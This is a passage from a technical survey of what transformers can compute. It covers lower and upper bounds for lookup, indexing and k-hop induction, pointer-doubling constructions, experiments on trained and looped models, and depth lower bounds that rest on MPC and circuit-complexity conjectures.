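The lower bound for the last layout follows Sanford and colleagues. Alice holds the entries in order of appearance, and Bob holds the shuffled names. Both know that the query is always name 0, but Alice doesn't know which of her entries is next to it. Her message must therefore let Bob recover any entry, which takes n log n bits, and the size of the layer must be at least a third of that.

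A layer of about this size exists, but its attention collects the whole prompt instead of looking up one token. Strobl and colleagues give each position its own coordinate, for a dimension of 2n + 2, and choose scores that make a token's weight depend on its symbol. The head's output then lists every token in the prompt, up to a common factor, and the position-wise network searches this list for the answer. With hard attention, one layer of any size fails once n is large enough. Two layers of dimension 7, with one head each, are enough for every n if the precision is about log n bits.

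In training, the layouts differed as the theory predicts, but the theory does not explain why accuracy on the hard one was so low. With name and entry in one token, 100 names per prompt and a vocabulary of 1,000 numbers, one-layer models of dimension 16 or 32 reached over 99 per cent accuracy. Those of dimension 4 stayed near chance, even when they started from the weights of the construction. With the records split and shuffled, accuracy was below 0.6 per cent, whereas copying a random entry from the prompt would have been right about 1 per cent of the time. Even with 10 names per prompt and a vocabulary of 20, the best average accuracy was 22 per cent. The lower bound requires only 29 bits for tables of 20 numbers, and four 16-bit numbers provide 64, so the small models must have failed for some other reason, such as the difficulty of finding a solution by gradient descent.

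Tables of this kind have one record per name. In a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, many arrows can leave the same point, so there can be far more arrows than points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give a model a point that only one arrow leaves and ask it to name the point at the other end. The start and end of each arrow are separate tokens in the prompt. They proved that, with M arrows, the size of a single layer must grow in proportion to M.

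Their reduction also starts from INDEX, with one bit per arrow, but the arrows must all be different and there should be few points. Ma and Sojoudi therefore arrange the M bits in an m-by-m grid. The start of each arrow gives the row of its bit, and the end gives the column and whether the bit is 0 or 1. This takes m points for the starts, 2m for the ends and one more, q, for the question. Bob replaces the start of the arrow he is interested in with q. Alice supplies only the ends, so she can't see which arrow he chose. With 1,000 points, m can be 333, so the prompt can encode 110,889 bits. In general, a single layer on a graph of N points needs a size proportional to N².

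Two layers can do much more while delivering fewer bits to each position. Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer model of size about N log N that carries out a complete depth-first search. The model follows arrows until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch, writing one point per step. Its first layer copies the preceding token, so that the end of each arrow also holds its start. They state that they prove no advantage in running time or in the number of parameters.

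### An index at the beginning or at the end

The question about Einstein also fails the other condition, because the answer position doesn't hold the name. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) studied this obstacle by itself in *Indexing*. Their prompt contains n bits and an index i, and the correct answer is bit i. The bits need no names because their positions identify them.

If the index is the last token and the model answers there, one softmax layer with a constant number of parameters is enough. This is the layout with entries only, and the construction again places the position numbers on a circle. If the index comes first and the model answers at a special end token after the bits, a single layer fails unless its number of parameters grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Two layers with a constant number of parameters suffice. (Recurrent networks, which read their input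 one token at a time, have the opposite preference.)

The proof for an index at the beginning resembles Kozachinskiy's earlier argument about composition, where the model also had to retrieve entry a of a string for a position that did not hold a. This proof also compares two bounds on a VC dimension, so it holds at any precision but only for models with a small output network.

Token order matters here only because the model answers at the last token. A causal mask makes no difference to a one-layer model, since the last token can attend to all the others. Without a mask, a model that answered at the index's own token would need only one layer, wherever that token appeared.

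In the two-layer construction, every token first attends to the index i at the beginning of the prompt and gets an approximate copy of it. The position-wise network at position k then compares i with k. If they match, it outputs a large marker together with the bit at that position; otherwise it outputs zero. In the second layer, the end token attends to the marker and reads the bit. The construction also works under a causal mask.

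Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained small softmax models, with two heads and a width of 16, on strings of 8 to 64 bits. They trained each configuration from five random starting points and recorded the best accuracy of each run on 2,000 test examples. The averages were as follows, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Index | Layers | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
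| Last | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First | 1 | 76% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| First | 2, with causal mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First | 2, without mask | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The 92 per cent is the average of five runs, four of which were perfect and one of which got stuck at 59 per cent. Otherwise the results match the theorems at every length, even where the theorems don't explain them. There are only 2,048 possible inputs with eight bits, and each training epoch had 50,000 examples, so the one-layer models were trained on practically every input many times and still failed. They could have passed 512 bits (16 numbers of 32 bits each) to the end token, far more than the 8 or even 64 bits in the string. A one-layer model of the same width with linear attention, a variant without the softmax, did learn the eight-bit task. Kozachinskiy and colleagues warn that a failure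 in training is no evidence of impossibility, and their warning applies especially to the shortest strings.

One-layer models that had learned to read an index at the end of 64 bits did not generalize to other lengths. They were right only 52.5 per cent of the time on 32 bits and 50.1 per cent on 128. Their position numbers were scaled to the training length, so they had probably learned the positions of the 64 bits instead of a general rule. The theorems do not guarantee that one model works at every length, since they allow a different model for each n. Results also depended on the position encoding. With rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, softmax models that should have been able to solve the task did so in all 12 runs at 32 bits but in only 6 of 12 at 64.

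### Heads that no width can replace

A layer can satisfy a bound on Hdp with a single head if that head is wide enough. For chains of hops, this is no help in an attention-only layer, which has no position-wise network. The argument by which Rajaraman and colleagues ruled out two hops with one head extends to k + 1 hops with k heads. It writes the parity of k + 1 bits as a string in which each hop takes one more bit into account. Two heads and three hops require strings of eleven tokens, built from the bits x₀, x₁ and x₂:

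| Tokens | Bit | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | x₀ | a 0 b 1 | a 1 b 0 |
| 5–8 | x₁ | 0 a 1 b | 0 b 1 a |
| 9–10 | x₂ | ? 0 | ? 1 |
| 11 | none | ? | ? |

For the bits 1, 0, 1 the string is a 1 b 0 0 a 1 b ? 1 ?. The first hop goes from the last question mark to the 1 in position 10, the second to the b in position 8, and the third to the 0 in position 4, which is correct because the bits contain an even number of ones. The symbol reached by each hop represents the parity so far, with a and b standing for 0 and 1 after the second hop. A block keeps the parity the same if its bit is 0 and reverses it if its bit is 1.

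With two heads, the score of output 0 minus the score of output 1 is s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the positive softmax denominators. This difference has the same sign as F = s₁d₂ + s₂d₁. Each of s₁, s₂, d₁ and d₂ is a sum with one term per token, and no token depends on more than one of the three bits. Multiplying out F therefore gives products that each depend on at most two bits.

We add up F over all eight strings, with a plus sign if the parity is even and a minus sign if it is odd. A product that doesn't depend on x₂, for example, has the same value for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 but appears with opposite signs, so it cancels. Every product is independent of at least one bit, so the total is zero. But in a correct model F is negative whenever the answer is 1 and at least zero whenever it is 0, which makes the total positive. This contradiction shows that two heads cannot make three hops.

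For a single hop, the theorem requires only one head, but the cancellation shows that one is too few. Take the INDEX strings with two pairs:

| String | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| ? 0 0 1 ? | 0 |
| 0 1 ? 0 ? | 0 |
| ? 1 0 0 ? | 1 |
| 0 0 ? 1 ? | 1 |

The two strings with answer 0 contain, between them, the same tokens in each position as the two strings with answer 1. With one head, the sign of a sum with one term per token determines the output, so adding the sums for the two strings in each pair gives the same total for both pairs. But correct answers would require the total to be at least zero for one pair and negative for the other. A single attention head without a position-wise network therefore fails at one-hop induction on five tokens.

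Bounds on the number of heads apply at far shorter lengths than bounds on size. The parity strings have 4k + 3 tokens, so an attention-only layer with 96 heads fails at 97 hops on strings of 387 tokens, even with unlimited precision. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that if k heads can compute a function with two possible outputs, they can do so with dimension 2k + 1 or less, so adding dimensions never makes up for a missing head.

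However, the proof depends on reading the answer directly from the heads' output. With a position-wise network after attention, one head could average the bits, and the network could use the average to determine their parity. By contrast, Sanford and colleagues' bound on size holds for any function applied after the heads. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Daniel Hsu for an intermediate case, in which the layer's output function is a ratio of polynomials. To compute the parity of n bits, the number of heads times the degree of that function must be at least n/4, so a layer with fewer heads needs a function of higher degree.

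## Following k links with about log k layers

A model that follows one link per layer needs k + 1 layers for k hops. The first layer copies each token into the next position, as in the two-layer solution for a single hop, and each later layer follows one hop. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k-hop induction, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so 16 hops take 6 layers and 1,024 hops take 12. Each layer has one head and a constant width, and the numbers have about log n bits. The construction also works under a causal mask, since hops only go backwards.

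### Doubling the jump

All positions compute their own pointers in parallel, and later layers reuse the pointers stored at other positions. Suppose position i already stores the index of position j, which is m hops from i. Position i can then attend to j and read the m-hop pointer stored there, which gives the position 2m hops from i.

In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. In the second, each position looks for the latest position whose copied token matches its own token. This is where one hop lands, and the position stores its number and its token. The third layer turns one-hop pointers into two-hop pointers, the fourth turns those into four-hop pointers, and so on. For the string baebcabebdea, the pointers are as follows, with a dash where the chain has run out:

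| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| One hop (layer 2) | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| Two hops (layer 3) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Four hops (layer 4) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

Single hops from the e in position 11 lead to positions 9, 8, 4 and 2, so the answer for four hops is the a in position 2. With doubling, position 11 attends to position 9 in the third layer and reads the pointer to 8, while position 8 attends to position 4 and reads the pointer to 2. In the fourth layer, position 11 attends to position 8 and reads the pointer to 2, combining two two-hop jumps into one four-hop jump.

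To follow a stored pointer, a head must be able to attend to a position given its number. Sanford and colleagues build such a head by placing the position numbers on a circle, as in the table lookups described earlier.

The second layer finds the latest match, which is harder. A head can do this if each symbol has its own arc of the circle, the arcs are far enough apart, and positions lie in order along each arc. The latest earlier token with the right predecessor is then closest to the query. A special start token scores lower than any match but higher than any other token, so it gets the attention weight when no match exists.

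Doubling requires position 8 to have its two-hop pointer ready when position 11 reads it. This is always possible in k-hop induction, because a chain that starts at position 8 never involves a later token. Under a causal mask, Chen and colleagues' chain of tables, with the query at the end, prevents it. The claim that k-hop induction itself needs about log k layers depends on an unproven conjecture.

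### Hop counts between powers of two

If k is not a power of two, the model adds up jumps according to the binary digits of k. Thirteen hops, for example, are 8 + 4 + 1. Each position keeps a second pointer for the running total. Suppose this pointer covers r hops so far and the doubling pointer covers m. If the binary digit of k worth m is 1, the position attends to the one m hops away and copies the running-total pointer stored there, which leads r + m hops from the start. If the digit is 0, the position keeps its current running-total pointer. The same lookup also retrieves the m-hop pointer needed for doubling, so one head is enough.

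In a three-hop lookup from position 11, the running total after the second layer covers one hop. The third layer produces the two-hop pointers. In the fourth layer, position 11 attends to position 8 and reads its one-hop pointer, 4, which is the correct destination.

This took four layers, whereas the theorem's formula gives three. The published proof updates the running total one layer too early. When a digit is worth 2m hops, it follows a pointer that covers only m. For k = 3, the third layer has only one-hop pointers to follow, so it reaches two hops instead of three. Adding one layer fixes the argument for every k that is not a power of two, and the count becomes log₂ k rounded up, plus 2. The formula is already right for powers of two, because the doubling pointer is the answer. The number of layers still grows like log k, but the correction matters when comparing the construction with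 trained models.

### What trained models learn

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers and a causal mask. Each input was a number k from 0 to 16 followed by 99 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The models had to give the k-hop answer at every position. Each model trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step. The narrower models had four heads per layer, a width of 128 and between 413,000 and 1.2 million parameters; the wider ones had eight heads per layer, a width of 256 and up to 4.8 million parameters. For each k, the researchers tested on 100 strings and ignored positions where the correct answer was "nothing found".

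For the narrower models, each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops they could learn:

| Layers | Largest k the repaired construction reaches | Largest k learned with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 (the largest tested) |

Sanford and colleagues put the threshold at ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so three layers should be enough for three hops. The results fit the repaired count better. The three-layer model's error was below 1 per cent for one and two hops but rose rapidly beyond two hops. The two-layer model got at least 10 per cent of tokens wrong on everything except a single hop.

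Models that were too shallow for doubling still did better than guessing. At 16 hops, the four-layer model got 61 per cent of tokens wrong, while guessing among four letters would get about 75 per cent wrong. The lower bounds do not apply here because, with a width of 128, one position can hold the whole string of 100 tokens. The hops are also short. In random strings of this kind, a hop moves back three places on average, so 16 hops cover about half the string. Sanford and colleagues mention the large width and the small alphabet as likely explanations.

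In the six-layer model, on a string with k = 16, the attention heads they plotted put nearly all their weight on single tokens. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token. Selected heads in the next five layers attended to the positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. The construction's heads would attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away, so only the fifth layer differs.

To check more strings, they measured how much each head's attention overlapped with the correct position for each number of hops. On the four-hop task, the four-layer model again followed the construction, with one-hop heads in layers 2 and 3 and a two-hop head in layer 4. On 16 hops, the same model had a clear one-hop head in its second layer but no clear pattern after that. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model changed its target with k, attending 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back. These overlaps are strong evidence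 of doubling, but they are correlations. A more direct test would be to alter a head's attention and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

Extra width could partly replace depth, but required many more parameters. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. A four-layer model of width 128 has 810,000 parameters, while the three-layer model of width 256 that roughly matches it has 2.4 million.

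Models trained repeatedly on the same 3,000 strings did almost as well as those that always saw new ones. With only 1,000 strings, they overfitted and failed at most values of k, but the deeper models failed less. The six-layer model was far more accurate on three hops than the four-layer one. The six-layer model had one-hop heads in layers 4, 5 and 6, enough for three hops. The four-layer model had such heads in only two layers, and it managed two hops but not three. Neither model had learned to double the number of hops at each layer, so the extra layers helped by letting the model take more hops one at a time.

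### One layer, used repeatedly

After the first two layers, every layer of the construction follows a pointer and reads the pointer stored there. This repetition suggests using a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that one layer with at most three heads and constant width solves k-hop induction if it runs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 times. They obtain this from Sanford and colleagues' construction by putting the different kinds of layer side by side in one wider layer, so the same correction applies when k is not a power of two.

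They also trained looped and ordinary models on strings of 256 letters, again with an alphabet of four. The models had eight heads and a width of 128, and the training set contained 4 million examples. Accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give about 25 per cent:

| Distinct layers | Times run | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
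| 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Every model that applied six layers in total solved the task, even when all six were copies of one layer. Depth therefore mattered much more than the number of parameters.

The results do not show that these models use doubling. Doubling takes seven layers for 32 hops, but six were enough here, and three ordinary layers nearly solved 16 hops. Even a one-layer model was right about half the time. The random strings must contain statistical clues to the answer, perhaps partly because Saunshi and colleagues built them so that all k hops always exist. Width may also help, since 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet carry only 512 bits, which 128 numbers can easily hold.

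*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) repeated the 32-hop task at the same length and alphabet size, with one training run per model. Looped models again clearly beat shallow ones. But on a separate counting task, more loops did not help the models extrapolate beyond their training data, so looping alone does not guarantee that a model learns a general procedure.

### Easy examples and hard ones

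Sanford and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of hop counts from 0 to 16. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that, for a related task, such a mixture can make learning efficient when it would otherwise be practically impossible.

The k-fold task alternates between k tables in the prompt and k hidden tables that the model must learn in training. For example, the model is told that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asked when John plays. To answer, it must have learned in training that a quarterback plays football, since the prompt doesn't include that fact. In the formal version, every table is a permutation of N items. If k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve the task by doubling, with the hidden tables stored in the attention matrices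 of its first layer.

Finding this solution is hard if every training example is a full k-fold question with only its final answer. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical query learners, which learn only from averages over the data, each known up to some error. Gradient descent is roughly such a learner. The bound shows that either the number of queries or their accuracy must grow like N to a power proportional to k. By the usual rule for converting accuracy into sample size, the learner therefore needs a number of examples or an amount of time exponential in k. Yet a number of examples roughly proportional to Nk contains enough information to identify the hidden tables.

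A short calculation shows where the signal goes. Suppose that a learner has a guess for each hidden table, and that each guess is right for a fraction a of the N items. Over random prompts, its rate of correct answers exceeds the chance level of 1/N by

(1 − 1/N) · ((Na − 1)/(N − 1))ᵏ.

With N = 5 and two of the five items right in every table, the factor in the large brackets is 1/4. For k = 1 the learner is right 40 per cent of the time, which is easy to distinguish from the 20 per cent expected by chance. For k = 16 its advantage over chance is about two in ten billion. If the guess for even one table is no better than chance, the advantage is zero, however good the other guesses are. A learner that sees only 16-fold questions therefore gets almost no evidence that its guesses are partly right.

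Wang and colleagues restore the signal by training on shorter chains first, starting with 1-fold questions, then 2-fold, 4-fold and so on up to k. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention matrices and one on the output weights. In the first stage, the first layer learns the hidden tables, and in each later stage one more layer learns to combine two jumps from the layer below. The researchers prove that a number of examples proportional to k⁴N⁶, up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

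Training on all these lengths at once also works, because the layers still learn in order. Until a layer has learned where to attend, it spreads its attention evenly and passes on nothing useful, so the layers above it receive no gradient.

In their experiments with N = 5, a five-layer model learned 16-fold composition in stages, and a four-layer model learned 8-fold composition from a mixture. They also trained a standard transformer, with position-wise networks and learned embeddings, on 4-fold composition. It succeeded when trained on 100,000 examples of 1-, 2- and 4-fold questions but failed when trained only on 4-fold questions.

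The proof covers a much simpler model than this last one, with one head per layer, no causal mask, no position-wise networks, and a width that grows slightly faster than kN. The model's value matrices are fixed in advance in the form the construction needs. Wang and colleagues found that these matrices receive no gradient on average if they start at zero, so the proof does not explain how a model would learn them. The hardness result also does not apply to k-hop induction, which has no hidden tables. The models in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* were trained only on 32-hop questions, and the looped ones still did well.

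*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) goes further in theory, with a curriculum method that learns to compose T steps using a number of examples and queries that grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

Doubling also needs a position for every table entry, where the entry's pointer can be stored and extended. Facts stored only in a model's weights have no such positions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts of this kind. They found that the models followed the links one at a time and that the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops.

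The data needed grew much faster. With 500 names and 20 relations, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but three hops took 200,000 questions and four hops took 2 million. The cause was the number of possible combinations of relations. When the first two links of a four-hop question always used the same relations, 20,000 questions were enough again. Training on easy questions before hard ones reduced the data needed considerably, but mixing them helped only a little, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' result.

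Looping gives such a model a second pass through the same stored facts. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tested this on two-hop questions with a transformer that ran twice. The loop let the model answer new two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on questions involving facts that had never been part of a two-hop question in training.

### Looking ahead in a graph

In a chain of hops, each position has one successor, so a single pointer describes where m hops lead. In a graph, several edges may leave the same vertex, so each position must store the set of vertices reachable within m steps. Merging the sets stored at those vertices doubles m. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposed that trained transformers search graphs this way, and looked for the merging steps by reconstructing how information moved between positions. In many of the attention operations it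 examined, a position did copy from a vertex on the boundary of its reachable set.

Ma and Sojoudi turned the idea into an exact construction by extending their two-layer model for depth-first search, described earlier. In that model's second layer, one head gives a high score to every successor of the current point and cancels the score of those already visited. The other head gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the model backs up only when no unvisited successors remain.

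This model cannot determine which successor leads towards the target. Ma and Sojoudi's larger model, with k ≥ 3 layers, can check whether a successor is within 2^(k−3) steps of the target. The range is 1 step with three layers, 8 with six and 128 with ten. The first layer collects both ends of each arrow, the second finds the immediate neighbours, and each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the range. The last layer selects the move. If no unvisited successor is within range, the model uses ordinary depth-first search.

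The construction needs a width proportional to the number of points in the graph, because storing a set of points takes far more bits than storing a pointer. It also needs attention without a causal mask, since the arrows may appear in any order and an early position may have to attend to a later one. It checks only whether each successor is within range, so if several are, the model takes the lowest-numbered one, which may not be the nearest. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not conclude that depth makes the search exponentially faster in the worst case.

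They also proved that training can find the two-layer search. The proof fixes the first layer and the value matrices and trains only the second layer's attention matrices, using gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. All training examples come from one graph shape, with its points renamed in every possible way, but the trained model still makes correct moves on every graph with the same number of points.

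In an experiment with 16 points, Ma and Sojoudi tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and it eventually chose a correct move in all of them. The last states it learned were those where the current point has an arrow back to the point the search just came from, so both heads raise the score of the same wrong move. This training result covers only the two-layer search, and Ma and Sojoudi leave open whether training would also find the layers that double the radius.

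## Depth lower bounds that rest on unproven conjectures

A transformer can use doubling to follow k links in about log k layers. Sanford and colleagues also proved that, if a conjecture about networks of computers is true, k-hop induction needs at least on the order of log k layers. Counting the bits in a single message from Alice to Bob does not help prove this lower bound, because after the first layer Alice's tokens may already contain some of Bob's information.

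The networks follow the rules of massively parallel computation (MPC), a model of data-processing systems such as Google's MapReduce. Many machines each start with a small part of an input of n words, where a word is about log n bits. In every round, each machine computes some function of what is in its memory and sends messages to any other machines. A machine can hold only about n^δ words, for some fixed δ below 1, and can send and receive no more than that in a round. The number of machines may be any fixed power of n. The model counts only the number of rounds and, as in the theory of transformers, ignores the amount of computation inside a machine.

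### How machines simulate a layer

Suppose a transformer's width times its number of heads is at most about n^δ. Sanford and colleagues proved that machines with slightly more memory than n^δ can compute the transformer's output in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers.

The construction uses one token machine for each position, which computes the query, key and value there and later applies the position-wise function. It also uses an inner-product machine for each pair of positions i and j, which computes how strongly i attends to j, for a total of about n² machines. Token machine i has to get its query to n inner-product machines but can't send that many words in one round, so propagation machines pass the copies on through a tree. If each machine in the tree forwards to b others, the query reaches all n destinations after D = log n / log b rounds, rounded up.

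The results return through the same tree. Each machine combines what it receives from the b machines below it into one weighted average and one total weight per head, just as Xavier combined the sums from Faye and Grace. A layer takes 2D + 3 rounds: one to hand out the tokens, D to distribute queries, keys and values, D + 1 to combine the results, and one to pack up the output.

Suppose the input has a million tokens, the width times the number of heads is 100, and each machine holds 40,000 words. The construction sets b to the memory per machine divided by four times that product, so b = 40,000/400 = 100. D is then 3, and a layer takes nine rounds. If the product grows like n^(1/3) and the memory like n^(2/3), a layer still takes nine rounds however long the input gets.

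A transformer with R + 1 layers can also simulate R rounds of MPC. Each position simulates one machine, and attention delivers the messages. A head averages everything that arrives at a position, so messages sent to the same position would be mixed together. Sanford and colleagues therefore copy each message into many coordinates, chosen so that at least one copy of every message arrives without overlapping another message. This requires a width of about the fourth power of a machine's memory, so the simulation is useful only if the machines hold fewer than n^(1/4) words.

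### One cycle or two

In the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, machines receive a list of n edges in arbitrary order, which form either one cycle through n points or two separate cycles of n/2 points each. The conjecture is that machines with n^δ words of memory need a number of rounds at least proportional to log n to tell which it is, for every δ below 1 and any polynomial number of machines. The two graphs look the same for a long distance around any point, and a search that doubles its distance each round takes about log n rounds to go that far.

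The limit on memory is essential, since a machine with room for all n edges could answer by itself. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026) uses a variant where one machine has about n words of memory and all the others have much less. Even this one large machine could allow fewer than log n rounds.

To apply the conjecture to k-hop induction, Sanford and colleagues write a graph with k edges as a string. The edge between points u and v becomes a block of nine tokens:

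★ u † v u † v ★ _

Suppose a chain of hops reaches this block from a later u. The last u in the block is in position 5, so the first hop lands on the † in position 6. The previous † is in position 3, so the second hop lands on the v in position 4. From a later v, the hops lead to the second ★ and then to the u in position 2. Two hops therefore cross the edge in either direction.

The chain never turns back, because it lands on the first v (or the first u) in the block, and the next hop must leave for the nearest earlier block that contains the same point. If the whole list of edges is repeated, that block always holds the other edge at that point, since the current edge does not appear again until every other edge has appeared. The full string is k/2 copies of the list, followed by the token 1.

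Take six edges that form either a hexagon or two triangles. Starting from point 1, six hops cross three edges. In a triangle they return to 1, and in the hexagon they end at the opposite corner. In general, the k-hop answer is 1 exactly when there are two cycles. (The published proof switches the two cases near its end, a slip that does not affect the result.)

Machines can write this string in a constant number of rounds, because each only copies the edges it holds. They can then simulate a transformer that solves k-hop induction. If the transformer's depth grew more slowly than log k, the machines could distinguish one cycle from two in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

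### What the log k bound requires

The theorem covers even values of k that grow like n^ξ, where ξ is a fixed exponent with 0 < ξ ≤ 1/2. The upper limit on ξ comes from the length of the string, which is 9k²/2 + 1 tokens. The lower limit is needed because the simulation uses about n² machines, and the conjecture applies only when the number of machines is at most a fixed power of k, the number of edges. If k were about log n, n² would be exponential in k and the conjecture would not apply.

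The width times the number of heads must also stay below k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, up to a constant factor. Otherwise the simulating machines would have enough memory for the whole graph. Under these conditions, and with about log n bits of precision, the number of layers is at least c log k for some unspecified constant c > 0. Similar reasoning shows that deciding whether a graph is connected takes on the order of log D layers, where D is the largest distance between two points in the same component. This result requires D to be at least a fixed power of n.

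The lower bound and the doubling construction both grow logarithmically in the number of hops k, but their constant factors differ enough to matter in practice. Even if the conjecture guaranteed a full log₂ k rounds, a simulation with nine rounds per layer would give a lower bound of only (log₂ k)/9 layers. For 1,024 hops, that is about 1.1 layers, whereas the doubling construction uses twelve.

The theorem implies nothing about a fixed model when k is small. One cannot compute an exact threshold from it for a model with 96 heads of dimension 128, but one can estimate the scale roughly. The heads together output 12,288 numbers per position, so k would have to be larger than that, and the string in the proof would then have about 680 million tokens. The small trained models described above needed about one more layer each time k doubled, but the theorem cannot explain this at 16 hops and 100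 tokens.

### Why the conjecture is hard to prove, and whether it still stands

Counting messages gives only a weak lower bound on the number of rounds. If a machine can receive n^δ words per round, information from n^δ machines can reach it in one round, from n^(2δ) in two, and from all n input words after about 1/δ rounds, a constant independent of n. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that the machines need more rounds to use this information than to receive it.

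This would settle a famous question about circuits. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a polynomial number of two-input gates, arranged in a number of levels proportional to log n. The value of a gate depends on at most 2ᵗ values t levels below it. If t = δ log n, that is at most n^δ values, which fit in one machine's memory, so machines can evaluate δ log n levels in a constant number of rounds. For example, a circuit with 4 log n levels takes eight such stages if δ is 1/2. Every problem in NC¹ can therefore be solved in a constant number of rounds.

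Therefore, if some problem in P, the class of polynomial-time problems, takes more than a constant number of rounds, then NC¹ and P are different. Schneider and Werthmann (2025), in *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing*, discuss such links between distributed computing and open problems about circuits. Their model allows only local computations that fit in a machine's memory. Covering transformers with arbitrary position-wise functions requires the stronger assumption that the conjecture holds without this restriction. There is a similar barrier to proving unconditional depth lower bounds for transformers without a causal mask.

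Danupon Nanongkai and Michele Scquizzato reported in 2022 that the cycle conjecture is equivalent to a statement about L, the class of problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n bits, not counting the read-only input. Telling one cycle from two is in L, since a program can walk around from one point and count its steps until it returns. The equivalence implies that if MPC machines could tell one cycle from two in fewer than about log n rounds, they could solve every problem in L that fast.

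The conjecture was still open in October 2026. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* and *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) both call it widely believed and treat it as a barrier to faster algorithms. That belief is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on that hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview with its two proposers and a prominent sceptic. The three are helping to organise an independent review of the announcements. The hypothesis is about much harder problems than the cycle question, so disproving it would not directly affect the conjecture.

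AI systems have proved separations too. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). P ≠ NP itself remained open. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams then noticed another result in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. By their analysis, the proof implies that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some a > 0, to check whether a list contains duplicates, though independent specialists have yet to verify this step. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* notes that earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. Separating NC¹ from P requires showing that some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. The new bound, even if it holds, is far from showing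 this, but this autumn's results make it hard to predict how long the question will stay open.

### A fixed number of layers needs little memory

Peng and colleagues use better-known conjectures to argue that deep transformers also have limits. They start from the observation that a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs only logarithmic memory.

To compute one output of the first layer, a program goes through the positions one at a time and keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator of the softmax average. It needs a few counters and partial results, each of about log n bits. The second layer uses the first layer's outputs at all n positions, which would take far too much memory to store, so the program recomputes each output when it needs it and then discards it. It can treat any further layer in the same way. Each layer adds another set of counters and multiplies the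 running time by about n. With 96 layers and 1,000 tokens, the program would take some 10²⁸⁸ steps, but membership in L depends only on how much memory it uses.

The argument assumes that the position-wise function can also be computed in logarithmic memory. This holds for ordinary networks, but not for the arbitrary functions that the MPC bound allows.

Some problems are probably not in L. To find out whether a path leads from A to B in a graph, a program that could guess the right arrow at every step would have to remember only the current point and a step count. NL is the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory with guesses of this kind. Finding paths is complete for NL, which means that if it were in L, every other problem in NL would be too. Circuit evaluation is complete for P in the same sense. Peng and colleagues conclude that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers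 solved one of the following tasks at every length, two classes that most theorists believe to be different would be equal:

| Task | Question | Classes that would be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does a path lead from A to B? | L and NL |
| 2-SAT | Can conditions such as "A or not B" all hold at once? | L and NL |
| Horn-SAT | Can rules such as "if A and B, then C" all hold at once? | L and P |
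| Circuit evaluation | What is the output of this circuit? | L and P |
| Mod 2 SAT | Does a system of linear equations modulo 2 have a solution? | L and Mod 2L |

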